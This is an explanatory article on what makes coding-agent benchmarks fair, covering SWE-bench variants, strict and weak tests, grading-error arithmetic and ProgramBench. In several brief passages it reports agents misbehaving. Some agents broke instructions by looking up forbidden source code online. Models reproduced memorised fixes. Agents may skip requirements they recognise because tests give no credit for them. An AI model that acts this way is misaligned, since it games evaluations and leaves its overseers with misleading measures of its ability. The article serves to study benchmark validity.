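# What Counts as a Fair Test in Benchmarks for Coding Agents

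## How a coding benchmark grades an agent

A coding benchmark is a set of software tasks with an automatic way of grading the answers. AI companies and academic researchers use benchmarks to compare coding agents, which are language models that work on software over many steps by reading files, running commands and editing code. The model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs its commands, so a score always reflects both the model and the scaffold. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of 300 tasks, GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

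Coding benchmarks grade agents mostly with tests, which are short pieces of code that run the software and compare what happens with what should happen. The tests that decide the grade are called hidden tests because the agent usually doesn't see them. The agent does see the specification, which consists of the task description, any documentation, and any hints the designers added. The main score is the resolve rate, the share of tasks on which a submission passes every required test.

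A resolve rate of 70% means that an agent can do 70% of the kind of work being tested only if the tests pass correct solutions and fail wrong ones, and the specification gives a capable engineer enough information to solve the task. Designers have found both conditions hard to meet. Most of the evidence on how benchmarks fail to meet them comes from SWE-bench and the benchmarks derived from it.

### One task from start to finish

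*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) draws 2,294 tasks from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an issue describing it. A developer with a fix submits a pull request, a bundle of code changes that often includes new tests, and the project's maintainers merge it if they are satisfied. A merged pull request that resolves an issue and includes tests provides most of what a task needs: a problem described in ordinary language, the code before the fix, a working fix, and some tests.

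In the task sphinx-8713, for example, the model must fix a bug in Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. Sphinx's napoleon extension formats the notes that programmers write about a function's parameters. A user reported that napoleon mishandled the heading "Other Parameters" when a setting called `napoleon_use_param` was on. The issue included examples for reproducing the error and a snippet of the code that the user suspected. The model gets this text and a snapshot of the repository from just before the fix, but not the developer's own change, which is the reference solution. In that change, the function that handles "Other Parameters" checks the setting and then does what the function for ordinary parameters already did.

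Jimenez and colleagues gave the task to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for such work. The model edited the right function but made it behave as though the setting were always on. Someone who tried only the case in the issue might well have accepted the patch (a set of edits to code), but it failed a test that builds the documentation with the setting off. Agents are graded the same way, although SWE-Llama was not an agent in the sense used here. It received the relevant files all at once and wrote a single answer, whereas an agent has to find those files itself.

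The grader resets the repository to the snapshot, installs the software, adds the developer's test files, applies the submitted patch and runs the tests. The task counts as resolved only if every test in two groups passes. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the snapshot and pass with the reference solution, so they check whether the reported problem is gone. Pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, pass both with and without the reference solution, so they check that nothing else broke. A test missing from the output counts as a failure. There is no partial credit, so a patch that fails a single test scores zero, as does a patch that the grader cannot apply.

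The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 regression tests. Nearly all the tests therefore check that the agent hasn't broken existing behavior, and often only one checks whether it fixed the problem. The grade depends heavily on how well that one test matches the issue.

Jimenez and colleagues selected the tasks almost mechanically. They collected 93,139 pull requests and kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed test files. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, keeping a task only if the software installed properly and at least one test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks whose tests crashed on the snapshot with errors typical of a missing name, because nobody can guess what a developer will call a new function. This left the benchmark's 2,294 tasks.

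This procedure establishes that each task has at least one passing answer, but not that other correct answers pass or that wrong answers fail. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, attribute this problem to developers mostly having written the tests to confirm a particular fix, with no need to accept every other fix that would work.

### Verified and Pro

By August 2024, the best agents resolved about 20% of SWE-bench. OpenAI, which was using the benchmark to track how much software work its models could do unaided, suspected that some of the remaining tasks were close to impossible. Its example was scikit-learn-14520, in which a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn noticed that one tool ignored its `copy` option and asked whether they were missing something. In the pull request discussion, the developers decided to retire the option, so the hidden test requires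 a deprecation warning that matches their exact wording and includes the version in which the option will be removed. An agent that sensibly makes the option work fails the test, because it never sees that discussion.

In a task from the mathematics library sympy, by contrast, the issue reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The test checks that `kernS` handles that same expression, so any real fix passes.

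To separate tasks like these, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review a random sample of 1,699 tasks, with three developers on each task. On a scale from 0 to 3, they rated how badly the issue was underspecified and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI took the highest of the three ratings on each question and discarded any task with a 2 or a 3, along with tasks that had some other major flaw. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for underspecified issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the sample. It kept 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks, deliberately including the longer ones, and named this set SWE-bench Verified.

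GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Some of that gain could have come from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the discarded tasks had included many that no agent could pass. OpenAI thought its rule was probably too strict, since an objection from one of three reviewers was enough to remove a task. Later audits showed that the rule was not strict enough, because some of the 500 remaining tasks still had tests that reject correct work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has a results page called *SWE-bench Verified* that now carries the label "Flawed".

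*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, changed the specification as well as the tests. Each task comes with a rewritten problem statement and a list of requirements that human writers drew up with the tests in view. Where it matters, an interface section also names the functions and classes that the tests will call, so an agent should no longer fail for picking a different name. Reviewers removed tests that were irrelevant to the description or too broad, and the team ran the reference solution several times to find and remove tests that pass or fail at random.

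The tasks are also bigger. A Pro reference solution changes an average of 107 lines across about four files, compared with 33 lines and fewer than two files in the original SWE-bench. Pro has 1,865 tasks: 731 public ones, 276 from private code that the team bought from startups, and 858 that it holds back to check later for overfitting to the public set. The private code helps guard against contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's tasks or solutions end up in a model's training data. For the public tasks, Deng and colleagues chose projects under licences that they expected AI companies to avoid when gathering training data.

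OpenAI endorsed SWE-bench Pro as the replacement in February 2026 but withdrew the endorsement later that year, as *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) recounts. The SWE-bench format has also spread beyond Python bug fixes. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists versions for Java and other languages, for issues that include images, and for building new features.

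### Valid tasks and valid outcomes

The sphinx and scikit-learn tasks follow the same rules, but only one of them measures what it should. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides terms for this difference in its Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which rests on two conditions. A task is valid if the agents that can solve it are exactly those with the ability the designers want to measure. An outcome is valid if an agent gets a passing grade exactly when it has really succeeded. A score is evidence of ability only when both conditions hold, because the first links ability to success and the second links success to the grade.

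Each "if and only if" can fail in either direction. Zhu and colleagues' best-known example comes from tau-bench, where an agent plays a customer-service representative with access to a company's systems. Some requests in its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the ticket, find the rule and refuse. Zhu and colleagues ran a trivial agent that returned only empty responses, and it scored 38%, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o at 35%. The tasks it passed therefore did not require the ability they were meant to test. Zhu and colleagues classify this as a failure of task validity, but it could equally be considered a grading failure, because the grading did not distinguish an empty response from a refusal. In practice the two conditions often fail together.

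The scikit-learn task has the opposite flaw, because an agent with every relevant skill still fails it. A strict test like this one rejects some correct solutions because it demands a detail the specification leaves open. A weak test accepts some wrong or incomplete solutions, which violates outcome validity. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which stronger tests for Verified exposed enough wrong patches that had passed to show that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were incorrect.

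Contamination can undermine task validity even when every test works correctly. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, the issue behind the task django-11099, Grosse explained that the web framework Django accepted usernames ending in a line break because `$` in a Python search pattern also matches just before a final line break. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z` in two places. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash only this task's identifier, and the model reproduced both the description and the fix. A patch recalled from memory is still correct and deserves to pass, but it is poor evidence that the model can find and repair a bug.

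Other benchmarks have such flaws too. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular benchmarks for various kinds of agents and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven.

### What grading errors do to a score

The link between success and the grade is simple enough to write down. A false rejection is a correct solution that the grader fails, and a false acceptance is a wrong solution that the grader passes. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check agents' work, uses the same two names. Let c be the true share of an agent's solutions that are correct, r the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, and a the share of wrong solutions that they accept. The score S adds up the correct solutions that get through and the wrong ones that get through:

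S = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a

This also applies outside code. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for language models that grade text, and calls it the classical misclassification relationship.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of an agent's solutions are correct (c = 0.80), the tests reject 15% of correct solutions (r = 0.15), and they accept 10% of wrong ones (a = 0.10). Then S = 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.70. If a better model raises c to 0.90 and the tests stay the same, the score becomes 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.775. The score rises by only 7.5 points when c rises by 10, because every difference in c is multiplied by 1 − r − a, which is 0.75 here.

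With these tests, a perfect agent would score only 85%. If leaderboard scores level off below that, it could mean that agents have stopped improving or that they are running out of tasks they can pass. OpenAI faced this question in early 2026, when the best score on Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so it audited the tasks that models kept failing.

The direction of the error depends on how good the agent is. A weak agent produces many wrong solutions, so false acceptances outnumber false rejections and its score is too high. As agents improve, false rejections become the more common error, and the score ends up too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) demonstrates the same pattern for language-model judges. In the illustration, the two errors cancel at c = 0.40. For an agent that is right 90% of the time, a would have to be nine times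 r for them to cancel. This is one reason strict tests have become a greater concern as agents have improved. In 2023, when the best model resolved under 2% of SWE-bench in its standard setting, correct solutions were so rare that rejecting some of them could hardly have changed the score.

If r and a are known, the true share can be calculated as c = (S − a) / (1 − r − a). Estimating them requires judging a sample of solutions by other means, and the uncertainty in that sample carries over into the corrected figure. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, tried such a correction on a study of how language models respond to pressure, using 48 checked responses per condition. The corrected difference between two conditions was 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to +19.7, which is too wide for the correction to be of practical use.

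Grading errors can change the order of models when r or a differs between them. If both rates were the same for every model, the errors would shrink the gaps between scores but preserve their order, as long as r and a together stayed below 1. The first agent, with c = 0.80, r = 0.15 and a = 0.10, scored 0.70. A second agent with c = 0.75 and the same a would score 0.7375 if its solutions followed the developers' habits more closely, so that the tests rejected only 5% of its correct work. The worse agent would then lead by almost four points. Running both agents again would not help, because a strict test tends to reject the same correct approach every time.

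Crayton found uneven errors of this kind outside coding. Models in that study answered questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, and an automatic scorer marked whether each answer made an unsupported claim. The scorer agreed well overall with labels from a separate language model, with an F1 of 0.916 (1 is perfect), but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. Those extremes are rough because there were so few responses per prompt. An apparent 9.3-point difference between two prompts shrank to 2.3 points under the other model's labels. None of the three comparisons that Crayton checked changed direction, so the study shows that scorer errors can distort results but not that they can reverse them.

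There is more direct evidence for coding agents. OpenAI reported signs that models that had seen a task in training were more likely to pass it, because they knew details that the tests required but the task description omitted. Contamination would then lower r for some models but not others. Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests they judged too strict in Verified, then regraded failed patches from the 30 best public submissions. If every patch that now passed were correct, each submission would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank, by up to ten places. Those figures are upper bounds, since some of the newly passing patches are surely wrong. But the ranks change because the gains are uneven, and close placings on that leaderboard deserve little trust until someone has checked the patches.

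### Terms that mean different things

Research papers use "overspecified" in two nearly opposite senses. Aggarwal and Hu apply it to tests that enforce details the specification never states, which leaves the agent with too little information. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork*, published a month earlier, uses it for task descriptions that tell the agent too much by giving away part of the solution. Each paper criticizes SWE-bench Pro for the problem it describes. The difference matters because adding detail to the description relieves the first problem and can cause the second. The terms below therefore don't include the word.

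| Term | Meaning | Other names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict test | Rejects some correct solutions because it demands a detail the specification leaves open | Overspecified test, narrow test |
| Weak test | Accepts some wrong or incomplete solutions | Low-coverage test |
| Underspecified task | Has a description that omits something the hidden tests require and that nobody could reasonably infer | |
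| Spoiler | Information in the description that gives away part of the work under test | Over-specification |
| Reference solution | The known correct change or program from which designers usually derive the tests | Gold patch, gold executable |

A strict test and an underspecified task are often the same problem, a mismatch between what the test requires and what the description says. The scikit-learn task is both, and a designer could fix it either by accepting any sensible handling of the `copy` option or by telling the agent which warning to raise. OpenAI uses a further label, "wide", for tests that check functionality the description never mentions and so fail agents that did everything it asked.

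Discoverable behaviour is anything that the agent can find out, with realistic effort, from the material and access it has, including material beyond the description. In the Sphinx task, the agent could open the neighbouring function and see how it treated the setting, so the issue did not need to explain that. But reading the scikit-learn repository could not have revealed the text of a warning that the developers had not yet written.

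## Which requirements it is fair to test

Whether a test is fair depends on what ability the score is meant to represent, so designers have to decide that first. If the score should show how well an agent implements a complete written design, the tests may check only what the design says. If it should show how well an agent handles the two-line requests that engineers send each other, the tests may also check things that a good engineer would work out without being told.

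Researchers who study measurement call such an ability a construct. A benchmark has construct validity if its scores reflect the ability and not something else. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to coding agents in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*. One part of construct validity is content validity, meaning that the tasks and grading cover every aspect of the ability. A benchmark that misses an aspect underrepresents the construct. Scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to the ability. Designers run both risks when they decide what to tell the agent. If passing a test requires a lucky guess, the score partly reflects luck. If the description answers every question in advance, the benchmark doesn't test the agent's ability to ask questions, which is part of the job.

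### Five kinds of requirement

Take an invented task in a note-taking program. The description reads: "Add a function `rename_tag(old, new)` that replaces the tag `old` with `new` on every note." The demands that a test could make of this function fall into five kinds:

- Stated requirements are in the description. After `rename_tag("work", "job")`, every note that had the tag `work` must have the tag `job`.
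- Implied requirements follow from convention or nearby code. The neighbouring functions `add_tag` and `delete_tag` are documented to raise a `TagError` when something is wrong with a tag, so `rename_tag` should do the same when the old tag doesn't exist.
- Discoverable requirements come to light when someone runs the program. An agent that adds `Work` to a note already tagged `work` sees that the note still has one tag. Capital letters evidently don't matter, and `rename_tag("WORK", "job")` should work too.
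- Open requirements have several valid answers. If the tag `job` already exists, the function could merge the two tags or refuse and report the clash.
- Some requirements are impossible to find. The new name may have at most 20 characters, because a phone app whose code is stored elsewhere cuts off longer ones.

Tests may check stated and implied requirements, and discoverable ones if an agent can find them with realistic effort. Where the choice is open, a test may check that the function behaves sensibly, for instance that no note loses its tags, but not that its behavior matches the reference solution. No test should check the 20-character limit unless the description mentions it.

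*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar standard to FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. The benchmark grades whether a project's maintainer would merge the agent's change. Lu, Pan and colleagues count a test as unfair if it is too specific, for example because it checks an exact error message, or if it checks behaviour that appears in neither the instructions nor the codebase.

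### Strict and weak tests as two differences between sets

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the sorting a compact mathematical form. The TestJack system writes extra tests for solutions that have already passed a benchmark, and about a third of the solutions it checked violated a requirement.

Let P be the task description, G the reference solution and T₀ the benchmark's tests. The requirements of the task are

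Q(P) = Qₑ(P) ∪ Qᵢ(P)

where Qₑ(P) contains the explicit requirements, which the description states, and Qᵢ(P) contains the implicit ones, which follow from the description together with the documented behaviour of the repository. (Designers disagree about behaviour that nobody documented.) B stands for the behaviours that something pins down. B(T₀) is what the tests assert, B(P) is what the requirements demand, and B(G) is what the reference solution does. In a well-formed task,

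B(T₀) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

so the tests check only required behaviour, and the reference solution does everything required along with some incidental things that its developer happened to choose.

Strict tests break the first inclusion because they check behaviour that the task does not require, B(T₀) \ B(P). Weak tests fail to check some behaviour that the task does require, B(P) \ B(T₀).

Suppose the reference version of `rename_tag` does everything in the list above and merges the tags when the new name already exists. Suppose also that running the program counts as a fair way to learn a requirement. The tests might then compare with the requirements like this:

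| Behaviour | Required | Tested | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replaces the tag on every note | Yes | Yes | Fair test |
| Raises `TagError` if the old tag is missing | Yes | Yes | Fair test |
| Ignores capital letters | Yes | No | Weak: a function that misses `WORK` passes |
| Merges the tags if the new one exists | No | Yes | Strict: a function that refuses and reports the clash fails |
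| Limits names to 20 characters | No | No | None |

A set of tests can be both too strict and too weak, and adding more tests does not always improve it. A test for capital letters would check a requirement that the current tests miss, but a test for the 20-character limit would create a second false rejection. The reference solution would pass both, so the designer could not decide which one to keep by running it.

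The description can also require something that the reference solution doesn't do. A correct test for that requirement fails on the reference solution, so a designer who uses that solution to check new tests will throw the test away.

The set that causes most of the trouble is Qᵢ(P), because what a description implies depends on who reads it. People leave out what they expect the reader to know. Yao and colleagues connect this to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which is roughly to say as much as the listener needs and no more, and to the features that customers never ask for because they take them for granted. They write Bᵢᴬ(P) for the implied behaviour that the task's author intends and Bᵢᴿ(P) for the part that a reader can infer. A description is underspecified when something is left over:

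Δ(P) = Bᵢᴬ(P) \ Bᵢᴿ(P)

One example comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks that its designers wrote from scratch. One task's description requires a program to accept an output file after a colon, as in `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`. The reference solution splits the text only at the first colon, so the file name can itself contain a colon. Many agents' patches can't handle such names. The description doesn't mention them, and it is hard to say whether it should have.

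What a reader could have inferred can't be observed directly, so Yao and colleagues use models as the readers. A model skips an unstated requirement q if most of its otherwise passing solutions fail a test for q, and ρ(q) is the share of models that skip q. If ρ(q) is at most one half, at least half of the models inferred the requirement, so TestJack counts a failure against the solution. Otherwise, it counts the failure as a defect in the description.

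This is a workable rule for an audit, but it makes today's models the standard for what is reasonable to infer. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that agents may recognise a requirement and skip it anyway, since training on tests gives no credit for untested behaviour, and that models may share the same misreading. If most models made the same serious oversight, the rule would excuse all of them, which is the wrong result for a benchmark meant to find such oversights.

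### The case for stating everything

The main argument for stating every tested requirement is that a failed task should show that the agent couldn't do the work. If the description omits a requirement, the agent may instead fail because it made a different but equally sensible choice, or because it had no way to learn of the requirement. Unstated requirements also favour models that remember the project from training, as OpenAI suspected had happened with SWE-bench Verified.

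In *Position* (2026), Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues argue that grading against a single reference solution is fair only if the description leaves the agent no real choice but to make the same decisions. They ask designers who keep a single reference solution to declare which of its behaviours are required and which are incidental. In the notation above, that means publishing the boundary between B(P) and the rest of B(G). But the researchers don't want every description to be that tight, because developers often ask agents to define an interface or choose between designs. They would rather have tests that accept many designs.

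*BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build backend services, uses one agent to propose extra tests that the current reference implementation fails. A second agent checks each proposal against the visible specification and the written description of the service's interface, and rejects any test that requires something those documents don't support. Such tests would make the benchmark harder without making it a better measure of skill. The second agent removed 113 proposed tests, most often because they were based on reading too much into the task, made unsupported assertions or relied on a gap in the interface description.

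By default, *ICAE-Bench* (2026) gives the agent a vague request for a software project and a simulated user to talk to. The best overall rate in this setting is 38.2%, but failures could come from missing requirements or weak implementation. To distinguish the two, the benchmark also varies how much of the requirements the agent sees on the same tasks, up to a complete requirements document. An agent that fails with the vague request but succeeds with the full document probably lacked information, while one that fails with both more likely has an implementation problem. This requires several runs per task, but it avoids having to decide in advance which of the two problems the benchmark should measure.

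### The case for leaving things out

*Maybe benchmarks should be broken?* (Jonathan Gabor, 2026) describes the opposite problem. Gabor asked GPT-5 mini to write a minimal clone of git, the program developers use to track versions of their code. The clone passed some simple tests written by another AI tool, but Gabor found four issues on closer inspection. Two violated the instructions, and new tests could easily have covered them. Another was a defensible design choice. The fourth was a security hole that let users commit and modify files outside the repository, which the instructions did not forbid.

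Gabor audits benchmarks, and by the usual standard would have judged a test for this hole too strict, because it penalizes the agent for something the instructions don't mention. Designers could meet that standard by adding a sentence that forbids writes outside the repository, but if they did this for every constraint, side effect and edge case, the benchmark would test only whether an agent can follow instructions and write code to order. A useful replacement for a software developer has to think of such things unprompted. Gabor suggests that this helps explain why benchmark scores have risen faster than agents' usefulness in practice, and encourages designers to leave requirements that would be obvious to a human developer out of the instructions.

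A stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex at a very high reasoning setting, did better on the updated tests on average but still left the hole in 75% of runs. Gabor ran it only a few times, so the percentage is rough. The result suggests that the first model's mistake wasn't a fluke, but it is weak evidence of how common such mistakes are on other tasks.

A reader of the post objected that a reasonable developer might also leave the check out of a first version, especially without knowing what the program was for. The reader guessed that the success rate would rise a lot if the request said the code was for a valuable commercial product. If so, the agents may have the knowledge and lack only the context. A benchmark designer could then state the program's purpose and leave the agent to work out which checks that purpose requires.

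*Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks* (Koutian Wu, 2026) describes a similar compromise in a benchmark of scientific tasks, for a task that involved building a model of photosynthesis in a leaf. A reviewer asked whether agents were failing for the right reason, so Wu and an AI agent tried other scientifically defensible constants and equations, some of which failed the grader badly. Wu refused to put the constants in the description, because finding them was the scientific part of the work and current agents can easily code a solver once they have them. Instead, Wu named the family of models that the grader expected. An expert can look up the constants for a named model but can't guess which of several respectable models a benchmark's author had in mind. Wu considers a task valid if a correct expert who reasons well can pass it, and hard if a correct expert has to work to do so.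 The description should contain just enough information to make the target unique.

This works well when the missing information is a fact the agent can look up. It helps less with Gabor's security hole, where the aim is to test whether the agent notices that there is a question.

### What any competent engineer would do

Both sides accept that some requirements, such as that the program must start, don't need to be stated in the request. A natural limit is to test only those unstated requirements that any competent engineer would meet unasked. The obvious candidates are keeping the software secure and not losing the user's data.

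*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests the first of these on a large scale. In its 450 tasks, based on 150 real vulnerabilities, an agent writes a function, a file or a large part of a repository from a description that never mentions security. One hidden set of tests checks that the code works, and another attacks the running program. The six agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and was secure on only 25.1%.

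Some of these requirements are plainly fair. In one task, the agent has to rebuild a service that imports settings from uploaded files in YAML, a text format for structured data. Kimi K3 read the files with the YAML library's default loader, which creates whatever kinds of program object the file specifies. Its code passed all 14 functional tests and failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader and passed both sets. Using the safe loader takes hardly any extra work, and it is hard to imagine a user who would prefer the default loader for uploaded files.

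But working developers wrote the benchmark's original vulnerabilities, so it can't be true that any competent engineer would have avoided them all. A more realistic criterion is that any competent engineer would call the omission a defect once someone pointed it out. Gabor's security hole probably meets this criterion, even if the reader was right that some developers would have missed it or put off fixing it. Under this criterion, an agent that fails falls short of a careful reviewer, but perhaps not of a typical developer, and the benchmark's designers should explain this when they describe the score.

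Even the more lenient criterion doesn't cover everything. Across all six agents, code was working and secure on 34.3% of attempts where the danger was a memory error, which a programmer can prevent with checks in the code at hand, but on only 0.7% where the danger was revealing private information. Wu and colleagues think this is because agents secure code as a side effect of writing it well and don't consider how people will use and attack it. That may be so, but they also describe the defence against revealing private information as a policy that an agent cannot find in the code. Every engineer knows not to send out stored passwords, but the program's owner decides whether employees may see each other's phone numbers. A test that assumes one answer is strict unless some document gives that answer. Only eight of the 150 scenarios involve information exposure, so a designer could check each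 by hand for such assumptions.

Wu and colleagues also reran four of the agents with an added sentence asking for code that was secure as well as functional. For three of the four, the share of working and secure code rose by 15.6 to 21.5 points, with GPT-5.6 Sol reaching 46.2%, while the share of working code hardly changed. So on many tasks these agents could write secure code but didn't do so unprompted. This is good evidence for Gabor's view, because a benchmark that already included the sentence would have missed the failure. Yet most tasks stayed insecure even with the reminder, and the share of working and secure code on information exposure tasks stayed near zero. On the tasks that stayed insecure, the agents lacked either the skill or the information, and the experiment can't show which.

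*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 60 deliberately underspecified requests, such as "Make this faster", written by staff-level engineers. One of the failures that motivated it is a database migration that makes the right structural change but irreversibly deletes records without asking for confirmation. Almost everyone would call that a defect, but a team that runs its migrations automatically at night wouldn't want the program to stop and ask. A test that looks for a confirmation prompt is therefore strict, because it would reject a migration that keeps a backup instead. A test that checks whether the records can be recovered would accept that migration. Testing the outcome and leaving the method open is especially important for unstated requirements, because the agent has had no hint of which method the designer prefers.

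An agent can't avoid losing marks by adding every safeguard it can think of. Some cases in sudo L7 reward an agent for raising a hazard that the request left out, and others reward it for doing only what is needed. Human engineers have to strike the same balance, but testing for it makes the benchmark designer's task harder, because the criteria have to separate necessary precautions from needless work, and competent engineers will sometimes disagree about which is which.

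FrontierCode contains a borderline example. The task is to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a program. Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer's criterion requires the whole message to go through the new function, but Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. Lu and colleagues defend the criterion by arguing that the agent's version will break if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its messages. That is a reasonable comment in a code review, and the instruction to use the function for every warning gives it some support. But the criterion is blocking, so a patch that misses it scores zero. Many competent engineers would write the agent's version, fix it in a minute when asked, and not regard their first attempt as a failure.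 The criterion seems fair as one of many that contribute to a score, but it is doubtful as a condition for any credit.

Designers can avoid part of the dispute by reporting results for stated and unstated requirements separately. Wu and colleagues do this with working code and secure code, which shows a difference that a single resolve rate would have hidden. Readers who care only about implementation can use the score for working code, and those who plan to deploy an agent's code without much review can use the score for secure code.

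### What current benchmarks represent

Few benchmark designers state clearly which ability they are measuring. Berndt and colleagues examined nine coding benchmarks from the launch reports for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. One had too little documentation to analyse. Of the other eight, only DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual came with an explicit statement of the ability they were meant to measure, and the researchers had to infer it for the remaining six. For SWE-bench Pro, they inferred "software development capability" from its designers' description of the tasks as realistic, but the benchmark more specifically measures the ability to change a repository to match a written issue. For five of the eight, a pass rate was the only main metric.

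Berndt and colleagues conclude that a high score on such a benchmark may be evidence of skill at implementation, but doesn't necessarily show that an agent can understand requirements, design a system, review code or maintain existing software. They call the study preliminary. One author assigned the labels with help from a language model, and they didn't systematically check how each benchmark's designers validated it. They found a gap between broad claims and narrow measurements, but don't claim that any of the benchmarks is invalid.

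The task labels are not much more informative. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, compared the reference solutions of 2,487 Python tasks from five benchmarks, two for fixing issues and three for adding features. They measured how widely each change was spread over the repository, how much of it was new code, and how central the affected code was, judged partly by how many other parts of the program depended on it. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three measures, including pairs with the same label.

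The three feature benchmarks define "feature" differently. FEA-Bench uses changes that add new functions or classes, and it gives the agent their names, inputs and descriptions. FeatBench uses changes to existing functions and gives no such hints. FeatureBench deletes working code for the agent to restore, usually leaving the outlines of the missing functions in place. If an agent receives the interface, the benchmark doesn't test whether it can design one. Shayanfar and colleagues therefore advise teams to check whether a benchmark gives agents the same information that their own engineers would. Otherwise, the benchmark may not test whether agents can design a change and find where it belongs.

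The study also found signs that hints affect how agents work. Among the tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved, its patches were typically larger than the reference solution on FeatBench, about the same size on FEA-Bench and smaller on FeatureBench. Hints may narrow the choices an agent has to make, but the benchmarks also differ in their projects and in how their designers built the tasks. The study didn't add or remove hints to see what changed, so it can't show that they caused the difference.

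Some newer benchmarks try to test the missing abilities. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) puts more weight on thoroughness, which Heiner and colleagues describe as covering unstated requirements that an agent should infer from the request and the surrounding code. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, and Grok 4.7 from 47.6% to 28.6%, so the gap between them grew from 7 points to almost 17. The wider gap could mean that inferring requirements separates the models better than implementing them does, but it could also be the result of larger tasks, since the reference solutions in version 2.0 change 67% more files on average.

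On sudo L7, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passes 52.2% of attempts, and 13 of the 19 models pass less than 19%. More than half of the criteria that can fail an attempt test something other than whether the code works. These pass rates don't estimate how often agents mishandle everyday requests, because the engineers built every task around a point where a leading model had already failed.

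## Undocumented behaviour: how ProgramBench and MirrorCode differ

Discoverable requirements cause the most argument when the agent has to work mainly from a running program. The agent can run the program as often as it likes but can't read its source code, and it must write a new program that behaves the same way. The documentation covers only part of what the original does, so the agent has to find out the rest by experimenting with it.

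Two benchmarks released in 2026, ProgramBench and MirrorCode, set tasks of this kind. At release, Claude Opus 4.7 solved none of the tasks in ProgramBench and 56% of those in MirrorCode. One possible reason for the gap is that ProgramBench tests behaviour that nobody could reasonably be expected to find.

### ProgramBench's tasks and results

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) turns 200 open-source programs into tasks. All are command-line programs, which a user runs by typing the program's name, often followed by a subcommand that selects a function and flags that adjust it. The smallest has 212 lines of code and the median has 8,635. The largest include FFmpeg, which converts audio and video, and the interpreter for the programming language PHP.

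The agent starts with the executable (the ready-to-run form of the program) and usage documentation. It also gets any images, audio or other unusual files that the tests use and that it would struggle to create. The file permissions let it run the program but not inspect the contents, so it can't use a decompiler to recover the source code. It may write its version in any programming language and organise the code however it likes. Each run is limited to 1,000 steps and six hours, with no limit on cost.

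The agent has no internet access. In trials that allowed it, a panel of nine language-model judges flagged 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs for cheating, mostly for looking up source code, which the instructions prohibited. The judges also disagreed a good deal about what counted as cheating, for example when an agent read the source code of a library that the program used. Yang and colleagues decided that blocking the internet was simpler and more rigorous.

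A separate agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes the hidden tests. It can read the program's source code and any developers' tests. It measures line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests, and keeps adding tests to reach the remaining lines. Yang and colleagues then discard any test that the original program doesn't pass consistently, and screen out weak ones. The median task has 770 tests. In the sample they measured, the tests cover 79.7% of a program's lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests.

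Many of the tests check behaviour that any user would expect. One such test, for the compression tool zstd, compresses 4,096 random bytes and confirms that zstd's integrity check accepts the compressed file. It then overwrites one byte in the middle of the file and confirms that the check fails.

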